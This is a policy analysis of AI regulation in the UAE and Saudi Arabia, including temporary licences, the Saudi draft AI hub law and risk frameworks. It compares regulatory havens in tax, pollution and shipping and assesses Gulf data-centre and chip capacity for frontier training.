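The UAE's Federal Decree-Law 25 of 2018, on "projects of a future nature", lets the Cabinet grant temporary licences for projects that use AI or other new technologies, even where existing legislation would prevent them. Applications go through the Regulations Lab, or RegLab, a government programme set up in 2019 to test new technologies and help write permanent rules for them.

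Driverless cars are the clearest case. In 2021 the Cabinet approved a request from the interior ministry to test them on public roads, and in July 2023 it gave WeRide, a Chinese company, the first national licence for self-driving vehicles. By late 2025 WeRide had permission to run commercial robotaxis in Abu Dhabi with nobody at the wheel.

Permanent rules followed in 2023, when Dubai passed its own law on autonomous vehicles. The law requires operators to compensate people their vehicles injure, and lets operators recover the money from whoever was responsible. Used this way, a temporary licence gives officials experience before they legislate. But a licence risks becoming a permanent substitute for a law, because the UAE government has been slow to finish rules before.

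A licence helps the host government watch the project, but the government may know little about the company's record elsewhere. Cruise, an American robotaxi company, was preparing a service in Dubai in October 2023 when one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian along the road. Cruise later admitted giving American investigators a false report about the crash. If a company will mislead its home regulator, a foreign government that relies on the company's paperwork is in an even weaker position.

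Two safeguards would address much of this. Applicants should have to disclose serious incidents and suspensions in every country where they operate, and the Cabinet should publish each licence, including its end date and the laws it exempts the project from. If licences are not published, an injured pedestrian may not know which rules applied to the car.

### Separate law in the financial zones

A 2004 federal law exempts zones such as the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market from federal civil and commercial law, but not from criminal law. Both have their own legislation and English-language courts, and Abu Dhabi's zone applies English common law directly. The federal data protection law exempts zone companies that already have their own data rules.

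On AI, the Dubai zone is stricter than the country around it. Regulation 10 of its data protection rules, in force since September 2023, covers systems that process personal data with some autonomy. A company has to tell people that it uses such a system, explain its purposes and principles, and keep a register of its uses. For high-risk processing, the conditions are heavier:

- The zone's data protection commissioner must have set audit and certification requirements, and the system must meet them.
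- The system may process personal data only for purposes that people have defined or approved.
- The company must appoint an autonomous systems officer, who monitors compliance much as a data protection officer does.

If the triage company opened an office in the zone, these conditions would probably apply, because its software uses health data on a large scale. The first bars a company from beginning high-risk processing until the commissioner has written the requirements. Elsewhere in the UAE, companies have been free to carry on because regulations were missing.

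Regulation 10 is still a data protection rule, so it would not cover a model that helps design pathogens but contains no personal data. Abu Dhabi's zone gives people a right to contest decisions made solely by software but does not appear to have a comparable rule for autonomous systems. A company that dislikes Dubai's requirements can therefore open its office in nearby Abu Dhabi instead.

The split also makes oversight harder. If a company in the Dubai zone sold triage software to a clinic in Sharjah, the zone's commissioner could examine the company's data handling, and the health authorities could examine the clinic. Neither would have a clear duty to check whether the software ranks heart attacks correctly. The new federal AI authority could close that gap by agreeing with the zones to exchange certificates and incident reports.

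### Saudi Arabia's three kinds of hub

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would allow foreign law to apply in ordinary commercial data centres. The Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST) consulted on it from 14 April to 14 May 2025. In its announcement, CST (2025) said that two of the draft's three models were aimed at major AI and cloud companies and their customers worldwide.

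A hub is either a whole data centre or a physically separate, clearly marked part of one, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). The three kinds differ in who runs them and whose law applies:

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A foreign government, the "guest country" | An approved operator | An approved hosting company incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
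| Who uses it | That government only | The operator and its subscribers | The hosting company's customers |
| Whose law applies | The guest country's | The guest country's | That of an approved state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated |
| What it needs | A treaty between the two states | A treaty, and an agreement with the operator | Saudi approval, but not necessarily a treaty |
| Immunities | For staff, premises, communications, data and technology | Unclear | None |
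| Time to wind down | Set by the treaty | Set by the treaty | 120 days, or longer if the notice allows |

If the Hanoi hospital stored its scans in a virtual hub in Riyadh, Vietnamese law would govern them, provided Saudi Arabia had approved Vietnam as a designated state. Vietnamese courts would have exclusive jurisdiction over the hospital's content. For private and extended hubs, the treaty would largely determine how the courts divide their work. An operator's activities outside an extended hub stay under Saudi law unless the operator has a specific exemption, according to Al Tamimi's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025).

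If an American cloud company ran an extended hub in Riyadh, the software of an Indian startup that subscribed to it might run there under American law.

### What the Saudi state could still inspect or stop

Under the draft law, Saudi officials could enter a private hub only in an emergency, such as a fire, according to O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*. Al Tamimi's reading is that the same provisions apply to extended hubs unless the parties agree otherwise, but CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds the wording on extended hubs' privileges unclear.

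The state keeps more control over virtual hubs. According to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*, it may "take action" if it reasonably considers that hosting or processing a customer's content could be a harmful act against the Kingdom or another state, or could interfere in another state's internal affairs. This is the closest the draft comes to a rule on dangerous AI. It could plausibly cover an AI agent attacking a foreign power grid, but probably not a model that gives patients bad advice, since that is not an act against a state. The clause is also broad enough to worry a foreign newspaper that hosts its archive in Riyadh.

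The Council of Ministers could also end any arrangement if diplomatic relations broke down, or to protect the Kingdom's safety, national security or sovereignty. The law's provisions would continue to apply during the wind-down so that customers could move their data. That is fair to customers, but if a hub were ended because of a dangerous model, the model's owner would have 120 days or more to copy it elsewhere.

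A supervising authority, which the government has yet to choose, would approve operators, keep a register of hubs and monitor compliance with international standards on security, privacy and lawful conduct. The draft has no clause on AI safety. O'Connell notes that the term "AI" appears only in its title, and *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, by the law firm CMS, concludes that the draft regulates neither AI systems nor models.

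### What could go unseen in a hub

Nils Rauer, an AI lawyer at Pinsent Masons in Frankfurt, hopes such hubs would let the EU's data rules and AI Act apply in Saudi Arabia without a complex procedure. Enforcing those laws would be harder than applying them, but the draft would help foreign courts do so. They could order a virtual hub to produce, disclose or preserve a customer's content, and Saudi authorities would help enforce final orders. This may be better than ordinary foreign hosting, where a regulator can wait months for another state's cooperation, but courts could still order only evidence that somebody knows to ask for.

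The guest country's law may also not cover what happens in the hub. Suppose a Vietnamese company ran triage software from a virtual hub in Riyadh for clinics in Kenya. The software would count as customer content, so Saudi law would give way to Vietnamese law. But Vietnam's AI law applies to organisations involved in AI activities "in Vietnam", and the company could argue that its software operates in Saudi Arabia and Kenya. The software might then fall under neither Saudi nor Vietnamese law. Kenyan officials could still act against the clinics, but they couldn't easily examine the software.

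A customer can use only the law of the state where it is domiciled or incorporated. Opening a subsidiary in a country with lenient law costs little, though, so the real protection is Saudi Arabia's power to refuse to approve a state. The draft would be safer if the authority approved only states whose AI rules cover systems run abroad, and if Saudi law applied whenever the foreign law did not.

In a private hub, the foreign government both uses the data centre and makes the law that applies there. If its army or intelligence service ran AI in the hub, that law might exempt the work, as the EU's and Vietnam's AI laws exempt purely military and security uses. Saudi inspectors would not be allowed in. Saudi officials might infer from the hub's electricity use that someone was training a large model, but they could not tell what the model could do. The treaty would therefore have to list permitted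 uses, require incident reports to both governments and allow visits by inspectors whom both accept.

### The Estonian precedent

In 2017, Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg to set up the first data embassy. Estonian officials had worried since the cyberattacks of 2007 that an attack or invasion could destroy the digital records the state runs on. The embassy holds copies of essential databases, such as the population and land registers, on servers in a Luxembourg state data centre. Estonia controls the data, and the rooms have protection similar to a diplomatic mission's, so Luxembourg officials normally need Estonian permission to enter.

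Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg most resembles the Saudi private hub, but it is much less worrying because its purpose is narrow. Luxembourg can't inspect the servers, but it knows what they are for, and a copy of a land register is unlikely to harm anyone. The Saudi draft would extend similar privileges to general computing. For virtual hubs, Bahrain's 2018 cloud law is a closer model than the Estonian agreement, which Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* treats as the precedent. The Bahraini law places data that foreign customers keep in Bahraini data centres under the law and courts of the customers' own states.

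### Is any of this in force?

Saudi Arabia does not appear to have enacted the hub law or signed a hub agreement with any country by early December 2026, about 19 months after the consultation closed. CMS describes the text as still a draft, under which the law would take effect sixty days after publication. The government may need the law less now. Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that analysts saw it partly as a way to obtain restricted American chips, and a first deal for those chips went ahead without the law.

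The Kingdom has not enacted a general AI law either. The binding rules that affect AI were mostly written for other purposes: the data protection law, the national cybersecurity authority's controls, rules on government data, and licensing for cloud services. Regulators of banking, health and aviation add their own requirements. The AI Ethics Principles are not binding, although Lexology's *Artificial Intelligence Law Saudi Arabia* notes that violating them could bring penalties under other laws, such as the data protection law. A guideline for government bodies calls for human review of all generative AI output, but it too is binding only where another law makes it so.

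In 2026 SDAIA published a national AI risk framework. Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI Risk Management Framework means for organisations* dates it to April, while Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority adopted National Framework* (2026) gives 14 July as the date of adoption. It is voluntary guidance for public bodies and companies, and it covers large language models as well as narrower systems. An organisation rates each risk from 1 to 4 for likelihood and from 1 to 4 for impact, then multiplies the two:

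| Score | Level |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Low |
| 3–6 | Medium |
| 8–12 | High |
| 16 | Catastrophic |

This simple method handles severe risks badly. An event with less than a 1 percent chance per year gets 1 for likelihood, and a threat to public safety gets 4 for impact. The score is 4, a medium risk. The framework's own example is an AI tool that helps civil servants draft internal reports, with a person checking every draft, and all eight of its risks are also rated medium. An organisation can still treat a possible public disaster differently from a writing assistant's problems, but the rating doesn't separate them. Rating any catastrophic impact as at least high risk, however unlikely, would fix this.

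The draft Responsible AI Policy would go further than the framework by adding registration and audits. It would set four risk levels (critical, high, limited and low) and include a sandbox for testing and certification, according to Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026). Companies that develop, operate or deploy AI would have to register with SDAIA and renew their certificate every year, starting with large companies and those in high-risk sectors, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation* (2026).

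Sources differ on whether the policy is final. Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Responsible AI Policy* (2026) shows SDAIA still processing responses after the consultation closed in May. In July, DGA Group labelled several other policies as drafts but not this one. Registration would give Saudi officials their first broad view of who builds and uses AI in the country, but the hub law could leave that view incomplete. If foreign law replaced Saudi law inside an extended hub, an AI company there could argue that it had no duty to register, unless the final text of the policy or the hub law required it.

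## How a regulatory haven works, and what happened in other industries

Saudi data hubs and Emirati temporary licences would create a haven only if companies moved to use them. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala compares AI developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast, but he names no developer that has moved to avoid regulation. Whether a move is profitable depends on much more than how strict the rules are. Tax, manufacturing and shipping provide decades of evidence on when companies move.

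### When moving pays

A company gains by moving if

E > M + C + S + W + K + L

where each letter is a yearly sum of money:

- **E (escaped rules)** is what the home country's rules cost the company, minus the cost of the rules that still bind it after the move. It includes tests, paperwork, delayed launches, and expected fines and compensation.
- **M (moving)** is the one-off cost of the move, spread over several years.
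- **C (customers)** is the profit on sales the company would lose, before subtracting the cost of the rules.
- **S (suppliers)** is the extra cost of chips, electricity and services in the new place.
- **W (workers)** is the cost of replacing staff who refuse to move, or of paying them more to do so.
- **K (capital)** is the extra cost of raising money from investors who distrust the new place.
- **L (legal protection)** is what the company loses by relying on weaker courts, patents or safeguards against the government.

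Suppose a French company makes triage software, and complying with EU rules costs it €5 million a year. Moving to a country without such rules would cost €3 million, or €0.6 million a year spread over five years. The company would also pay an extra €0.2 million a year for suppliers, €0.5 million for staff and €0.4 million for capital, and weaker legal protection would cost it €0.3 million a year. Leaving aside the effect on customers, moving would cost €2 million a year in total.

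| Choice (in millions of euros a year) | E | C | Other losses | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move and keep selling in the EU | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Move and give up EU customers worth 8 | 5 | 8 | 2 | −5 |
| Move and give up EU customers worth 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | +2 |

In the first case, the company avoids few of the EU AI Act's requirements, because the Act covers anyone who sells a system in the EU, wherever they are based. In the other two, it avoids all of them but loses its European sales, so leaving makes sense only if those sales are worth less than €3 million. Companies that sell little in the strict market are therefore the most likely to leave.

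A host government can also make S or K negative by offering cheap electricity or state investment. A Gulf government could attract a developer this way without relaxing any rules, so a developer's arrival there is weak evidence that the country is a regulatory haven.

### Moving the company, the computing or the use

A company can move only its legal home, its computing work, or the place where its product is used, and each move avoids different rules.

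| What moves | Example | Rules it may escape | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal home | The French company re-registers in Dubai | Taxes and duties tied to being a French company | Few, if only the paperwork moves |
| Computing work | It trains its model in Riyadh | Rules that apply where training takes place | Suppliers, above all of chips, which US export controls restrict |
| Use | It tries an unproven version on patients in a country without testing rules | Rules that protect EU patients | Few, if a hospital agrees |

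Moving only the computing can be very profitable if the law covers an activity at home but not the finished product. Google scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law has a "fair use" defence. Europeans could search the service, but European copyright law did not reach the scanning. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes a similar gap in the EU AI Act. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU. In the inequality, E would be large and C would be zero.

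### Profits that move on paper

Companies can move large profits to tax havens while moving hardly any real activity. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) compares companies' pre-tax profits with the wages they paid. Local companies typically made 30 to 40 cents of profit for each dollar of wages. Foreign-owned companies made slightly less in high-tax countries, but in Ireland they booked about $8 of profit per dollar of wages.

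The economists counted most of the excess in havens as profit shifted from elsewhere. They found that foreign companies' use of more machinery could explain no more than a tenth of it. A separate method, based on cross-border payments for services and interest, gave a similar total. They estimated that in 2015 multinationals shifted to havens 36 percent of the profits they made outside their home countries.

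Gidron, Wier and Zucman estimate in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023* that multinationals shifted 4 percent of their foreign profits to tax havens in 1975 and 34 percent, or $1,038 billion, in 2023. The estimates for years before 2015 are rougher because they assume that American companies always did about half of the shifting. German tax records provide similar evidence. Clifford, Miethe and Semelet found that corporate groups paid less tax after adding a subsidiary in a haven, and that larger groups were more likely to have one.

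The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, objects that such estimates confuse legitimate tax competition among developed countries with evasion. Much of this shifting is legal, and Ireland and the Netherlands receive the most shifted profit. But the objection concerns whether the practice is wrong, and it does little to weaken the evidence that profits move.

Governments have had some success in reducing profit shifting to tax havens. The share of foreign profits going to havens rose by 0.7 percentage points a year from 1982 to 2015 and then fell by 0.3 points a year. American companies account for the whole decline since 2018, while the share among other countries' companies rose from 27 to 31 percent. The United States tightened its rules, but it also cut its corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent, which gave its companies less reason to move profits abroad. A haven can thus lead stricter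 countries to change their own laws.

In 2021, more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15 percent, which many began to apply in 2024. In 2026 they exempted American companies from parts of it. International minimum standards for AI could face the same problem, since most leading developers are American.

### Factories that moved less than people feared

Economists distinguish two claims about pollution. The *pollution haven effect* is that stricter rules in one country push some dirty production into others. The *pollution haven hypothesis* is the much stronger claim that freer trade concentrates dirty industries in the countries with the weakest rules. Recent research supports the effect but has found little clear evidence for the hypothesis.

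Early studies often failed to find even the effect. Levinson and Taylor (2004), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, explained how the measurements could go wrong. The data missed some differences between industries or places. For example, a region with cheap coal may attract steel mills and then regulate them strictly because its air is bad, which makes strict rules look harmless to steelmaking. Trade can also influence the rules, as when a government regulates an industry less strictly because imports already threaten it. And if an industry's dirtiest factories close, its average measured cost of controlling pollution falls just as imports rise, because the remaining factories spend less on it.

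Levinson and Taylor corrected for these problems using data on 130 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. They compared changes in each industry's pollution control costs with changes in its net imports from Canada and Mexico. Industries whose costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports. For the 20 industries hit hardest, the increase in net imports they attributed to regulation was more than half of the total growth in trade.

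This is good evidence that rules shift trade, but weaker evidence that companies move to countries with lax rules. Foreign rivals may have grown instead, and Canada had environmental laws of its own. For most industries, controlling pollution was a small expense compared with wages and materials, so E seldom outweighed the other terms.

### Ships that change their flag

A shipowner can register a vessel in a country it has no other connection to, an arrangement that critics call a flag of convenience. The owner pays low taxes and can hire a cheap crew from anywhere, and the ship never has to visit the country. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 percent of the world's shipping tonnage. The flag country is mainly responsible for enforcing safety rules on its ships, but it also earns fees from their owners and may be far from any accident.

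In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Fourteen European maritime authorities agreed in 1982 on a joint system of port inspections, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU). It works in four steps:

1. The authorities rate each ship's risk from its type, age, flag, operator and past inspections. They normally inspect high-risk ships every five or six months and low-risk ships every two or three years.
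2. An inspector boards the ship in port and checks its papers and condition, looking further if something seems wrong.
3. If the faults are serious, the ship may not leave until its owner repairs them.
4. Ships that inspectors detain repeatedly can lose access to every port in the region.

The inspectors hold ships to international conventions even if the flag country has not joined them. A lax flag therefore gives the owner no legal advantage in port. Detention is also expensive, because a ship that cannot sail earns nothing. In 2025 inspectors detained ships in 4.18 percent of inspections, and the authorities banned 19 ships, according to the Paris MoU (2026).

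The system also grades flags over three years. Its yardstick is a detention rate of 7 percent, with an allowance for bad luck. A flag with 44 inspections would expect about three detentions at that rate and goes on the black list only if it has more than six. These are four of the ten flags on the current black list, from the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026):

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | Limit before the black list |
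|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 32% | 15 |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 29% | 21 |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23% | 25 |
| Vietnam | 44 | 9 | 20% | 6 |

None of the three largest registries is on the black list. The International Chamber of Shipping's *Flag State Table 2018* (2023) explains that ships whose flags are missing from the inspectors' white lists tend to face more inspections. A registry that wants large shipping companies as customers therefore has a reason to police its fleet, though owners of the worst ships can still turn to smaller registries. Vietnam is on the black list, but its registry mainly serves Vietnamese owners, and a country can enforce its rules badly without trying to be a haven.

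More than 70 percent of the ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not had a port inspection that year, according to a study reported by TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper. Many safe ships also go a year without an inspection, so this doesn't show that inspections fail, but it suggests that the authorities could choose their targets better. A sister agreement for Asia and the Pacific, the Tokyo MoU, covered 19,980 ships in 2025 and credits inspections with reducing accidents, according to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. Newer ships and better navigation may explain part of the decline in accidents.

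### What carries over to AI

Judging by the tax record, rules tied to a company's legal home may be easy to avoid. If a country required only companies registered there to test models for severe risks, a developer could escape the duty by re-registering elsewhere. A rule that applies to everyone who sells or uses a system in the country is much harder to avoid.

The evidence on pollution rules suggests comparing the cost of AI rules with a company's other costs. A frontier developer may spend billions of dollars on chips and electricity, so safety tests and incident reports would rarely cost enough to justify a move. A ban, or a review that delayed a launch by a year, could cost as much as the product is worth. Such rules are the AI equivalent of the pollution rules faced by the 20 hardest-hit industries.

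The port inspection model suits AI products that institutions buy. If Vietnam's health ministry required evidence of testing before it bought a product, the rule would apply equally to suppliers in Lyon and Dubai. Several countries could share the results, so that software rejected in Hanoi would face a closer check in Jakarta. Ship inspectors can rely on agreed conventions, but no comparable standard exists for AI models.

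The comparison with shipping fails for AI models that anyone can download. A ship must enter a port to earn money, but a person seeking help with a weapon can run a copied model at home without being inspected. Closing an AI haven would not recall the copies already made there. Even with ships, the country that suffers the damage may never get to inspect the ship. The *Amoco Cadiz* was bound for Rotterdam, but its oil polluted beaches in Brittany.

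There is also far less data on AI. Economists studied tax havens through national accounts, and port authorities keep records of every inspection, but no official series tracks where companies train AI models or why they train them there. Levinson and Taylor published their result nearly two decades after the period it covers. The lack of measured AI havens in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that none are forming.

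### Governments and companies as strategic players

Lancieri and colleagues treat regulation as a game in three steps. First, a government regulates conduct on its own territory. Companies then comply, withdraw from the market, or evade the rules by moving an activity abroad while still hoping to serve the same customers. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad. The United States extended its law in 2018, after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give investigators emails stored in Europe. Congress responded with the CLOUD Act, which made American companies hand over data wherever they keep it.

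Lancieri and colleagues consider evasion "relatively rare", even for digital products that are cheap to deliver from abroad, partly because companies expect governments to respond in this way. This is an informed judgement based on examples, not a count of cases. The response works best for large markets. A company might give up Vietnamese customers to avoid a rule that it would accept in order to keep European ones.

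A company can also share its gains with the country that shelters it. Ireland presented itself as a low-tax, low-regulation base within the EU, and technology companies brought well-paid jobs and exports. The government then had a reason to keep its rules favourable, while much of the harm fell on other EU countries. Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched the incentives. Growth-driven states are open to the same bargain, especially if the ministry regulating AI must also meet investment targets.

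Regulatory competition can eventually lead to many local rules existing side by side, common international rules, one country's rules spreading to others, or fragmented markets. For AI, Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation with occasional cooperation between allies. Companies would then have more differences between rules to exploit, but would find it harder to serve the whole world from one haven.

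The strongest candidate for an AI haven may be the United States rather than a developing country. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the American executive order of January 2025, which withdrew earlier safety measures, as a possible invitation to move there. A European developer that moved would find customers, chips, engineers and investors, so most of the terms on the right of the inequality would be small or even negative. None of the five growth-driven states can offer as much.

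### Abiri's case against deregulating to win a race

A threat to leave can weaken rules even if moving would lose the company money, because officials cannot see its accounts. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) collects several such warnings. OpenAI told the British government in April 2025 that investment in AI infrastructure would go to places whose rules encourage development. In a survey by the industry group Tech Nation, 43 percent of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. But considering a move does not commit founders to it, and they also had other reasons to look abroad, such as the larger pool of capital in the United States.

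Abiri's main target is the belief that a country should drop safety rules to win an AI race. He argues that this makes sense only if three assumptions are all true:

- **The lead must last.** Abiri finds that it does not, because the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025.
- **The rules must slow development considerably.** He answers that clear rules can speed it up by removing uncertainty, and notes that China, the supposed lawless rival, held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months for a security assessment.
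- **Getting there first must make the country safer.** He argues that dangerous capabilities soon spread to its rivals, so it ends up facing the risks it declined to control.

Abiri's evidence on the lead is stronger than his evidence on the cost of rules. Leading Chinese systems were still only months behind in mid-2026. Somebody who expects AI to speed up its own development could reply that a few months' lead might grow, and a ranking from 2025 can't show whether it will. On costs, Abiri cites a survey in which investors wanted clear rules, but it was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. He also concedes that badly designed rules can do damage, as when American banking reform raised costs most sharply for small banks.

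The pollution evidence also complicates Abiri's case. He relies on studies in which environmental rules encouraged innovation, while Levinson and Taylor found that such rules increased imports. Both can be true, since a country may gain electric car production and lose some steelmaking. A government should therefore expect some companies to leave even if its rules are good for the economy as a whole.

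Abiri writes about great powers, whereas countries like Vietnam and Indonesia want investment and have no lead to protect. The case for light rules is even weaker for these countries if most of AI's economic benefit comes from using it, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, argues. Factories and hospitals can benefit from AI without their country hosting an untested frontier model.

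### Can competition between legal systems improve rules?

Some scholars welcome competition between legal systems because companies that can leave give governments a reason to correct pointless or badly written rules. Countries can also try different approaches and copy what works.

The classic example is American company law. A company can incorporate in any state, and about two-thirds of the largest companies have chosen Delaware. In 1974 the law professor William Cary called this a race to the bottom, in which states competed to please managers at shareholders' expense. Roberta Romano, another law professor, replied that investors would pay less for shares in companies governed by bad law, so managers would have to choose good law. In 2001 Robert Daines found that companies incorporated in Delaware were worth somewhat more than similar ones elsewhere, but later research found that the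 difference had faded.

Romano's argument holds only if the people affected by a law can respond to it, as shareholders can by selling their shares. But a patient in Hanoi does not choose where the maker of her hospital's triage software is based, and someone harmed by a weapon designed with an AI model may never have heard of the country that hosted the developer. In such cases, competition is likely to favour companies and host governments at other people's expense.

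Shipping suggests that a regulatory haven can work if somebody penalizes companies for choosing bad rules. The large registries have a reason to keep their ships safe because ports penalize those that don't. Hospitals that bear no-fault liability for AI, as Vietnam's do for high-risk systems, could have a similar effect by preferring suppliers from countries with reliable testing.

*Regulatory Markets* (2026) proposes a more controlled kind of competition. Governments would license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators could compete to find cheaper and better ways to achieve the results governments demand. Unlike a haven, a private regulator that attracted customers by ignoring dangers could lose its licence.

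## Could the training of frontier models move to these countries?

The United States was the strongest candidate for an AI haven partly because few other places can supply what a frontier developer needs: hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, the electricity to run them, tens of billions of dollars, specialised staff, and trade secrets about how to train a model. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have money and energy, and American companies have begun to supply the chips. None of the five countries has the staff or the trade secrets of a frontier developer.

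### What each country could offer

Amazon is building a campus for Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, which gives a sense of the scale. According to Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, it will draw 2.2 gigawatts (GW), about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce, and hold around a million AI chips. The five countries are far from that:

| Country | Chips | Data centres | Money |
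|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Approval in 2025 for up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips; since July 2026 approved companies need no licence | First 200 megawatts (MW) of a planned 5 GW campus built but not yet in service | Large sovereign funds |
| Saudi Arabia | Approval in 2025 for up to 35,000 | 467 MW of all kinds in early 2023; target of 3 GW by 2030 | Large sovereign fund |
| India | More than 38,000 in a subsidised national facility | Foreign cloud companies are building large sites | Largest state grant for a model: $112 million |
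| Indonesia | Nvidia has asked its partners to hold back servers since November 2026 | 580 MW of all kinds; target of 1.3 GW | Seeking foreign investors |
| Vietnam | No known cluster of this size | No known site of this size | Depends on foreign investors |

Dozens of projects share India's national facility, which has less than 4 percent as many chips as Amazon's campus, though the types differ. Google said in October 2025 that it would spend $15 billion on an AI hub in the Indian city of Visakhapatnam, but the company would control the chips there.

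Indonesia's budget looks too small for frontier work. *Govt eyes Nvidia investment to increase data center capacity* (Lempp, 2026) reports a senior minister's estimate that reaching 1.3 GW would cost about $1 million per megawatt, or $720 million in all. Abu Dhabi's first gigawatt is costing $30 billion, or $30 million per megawatt. Even the construction contract for a 100 MW site in Riyadh comes to about $10 million per megawatt, based on the estimate in MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). The Indonesian figure probably leaves out the chips and much else.

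Staff are easier to move than power stations, and the Gulf states can offer high salaries free of income tax. Abu Dhabi has already recruited the people who make its Falcon models. But a small team that adapts another company's model, as K2 Think's developers did, does not need the same knowledge as a team that trains a frontier model from scratch.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The American and Emirati presidents attended the launch of the UAE–US AI Campus in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 leads the project. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

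Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December that the buildings for the campus's first 200 MW were complete. They are now entering commissioning, the testing that comes before normal use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. These buildings account for 4 percent of the campus's planned capacity, none of which appears to be running for customers.

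War has made the rest less certain. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites officials and executives who expect the UAE to spread the later phases across several sites, some of them underground. G42 says work is going as planned. A developer would also have to weigh the risk of losing a months-long training run, or the model itself, to a missile.

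Electricity may become a limit even in the Gulf. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

### Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN

HUMAIN has announced more than it has built:

| Project | Planned size | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre with xAI, the developer of Grok, as first customer | About 500 MW | Announced in 2025 |
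| Campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea | 1.5 GW | Work on the first 100 MW began by September |
| Al-Saad site, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 | Out to tender in October |
| Additional Nvidia systems | 84 MW, about 27,000 chips | First deliveries due at the end of 2026 |

Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42* reports the xAI plan and that HUMAIN's projects are to use about 600,000 Nvidia chips. The 2025 US approval covered 6 percent of that number. The Oxagon figures are from MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026), and the chip count for the Nvidia deal is from EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026).

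HUMAIN's customers are mostly foreign. Of the 84 MW in its expanded Nvidia deal, 50 MW is for an American customer that the company has not named (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). HUMAIN has also signed Nebius, a Dutch company that rents out AI computing, as the first customer for its campus in Neom, the Red Sea development that includes Oxagon (Arab News, *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*, 2026). When a cloud company rents chips and then rents them out again, Saudi officials may not know who is training which models on them.

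In November HUMAIN signed two loans worth up to $667 million with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that up to $293 million will buy chips for about 25 MW, and up to $373 million will pay for power connections for as much as 1 GW. The connections could therefore support up to 40 times as much computing as the chip loan will buy. Al-Kinani's *Saudi Arabia's AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (2026) reports that the country may need another 2.5 to 5 GW of generating capacity for data centres by 2030.

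### What the United States asked for in return

Nvidia's best chips are subject to American export controls wherever they go, so the US government can set terms for the Gulf data centres that use them. In November 2025 it let G42 and HUMAIN each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The statement did not list the requirements, and two months later the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommended publishing them.

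A cluster of 35,000 chips would not keep a developer at the frontier in 2026, but it could train a serious model. If each chip performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and the cluster achieves 40 percent of that in practice, it would perform 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. It would reach 10²⁶ operations, the computing threshold in South Korea's AI law, in about 33 days.

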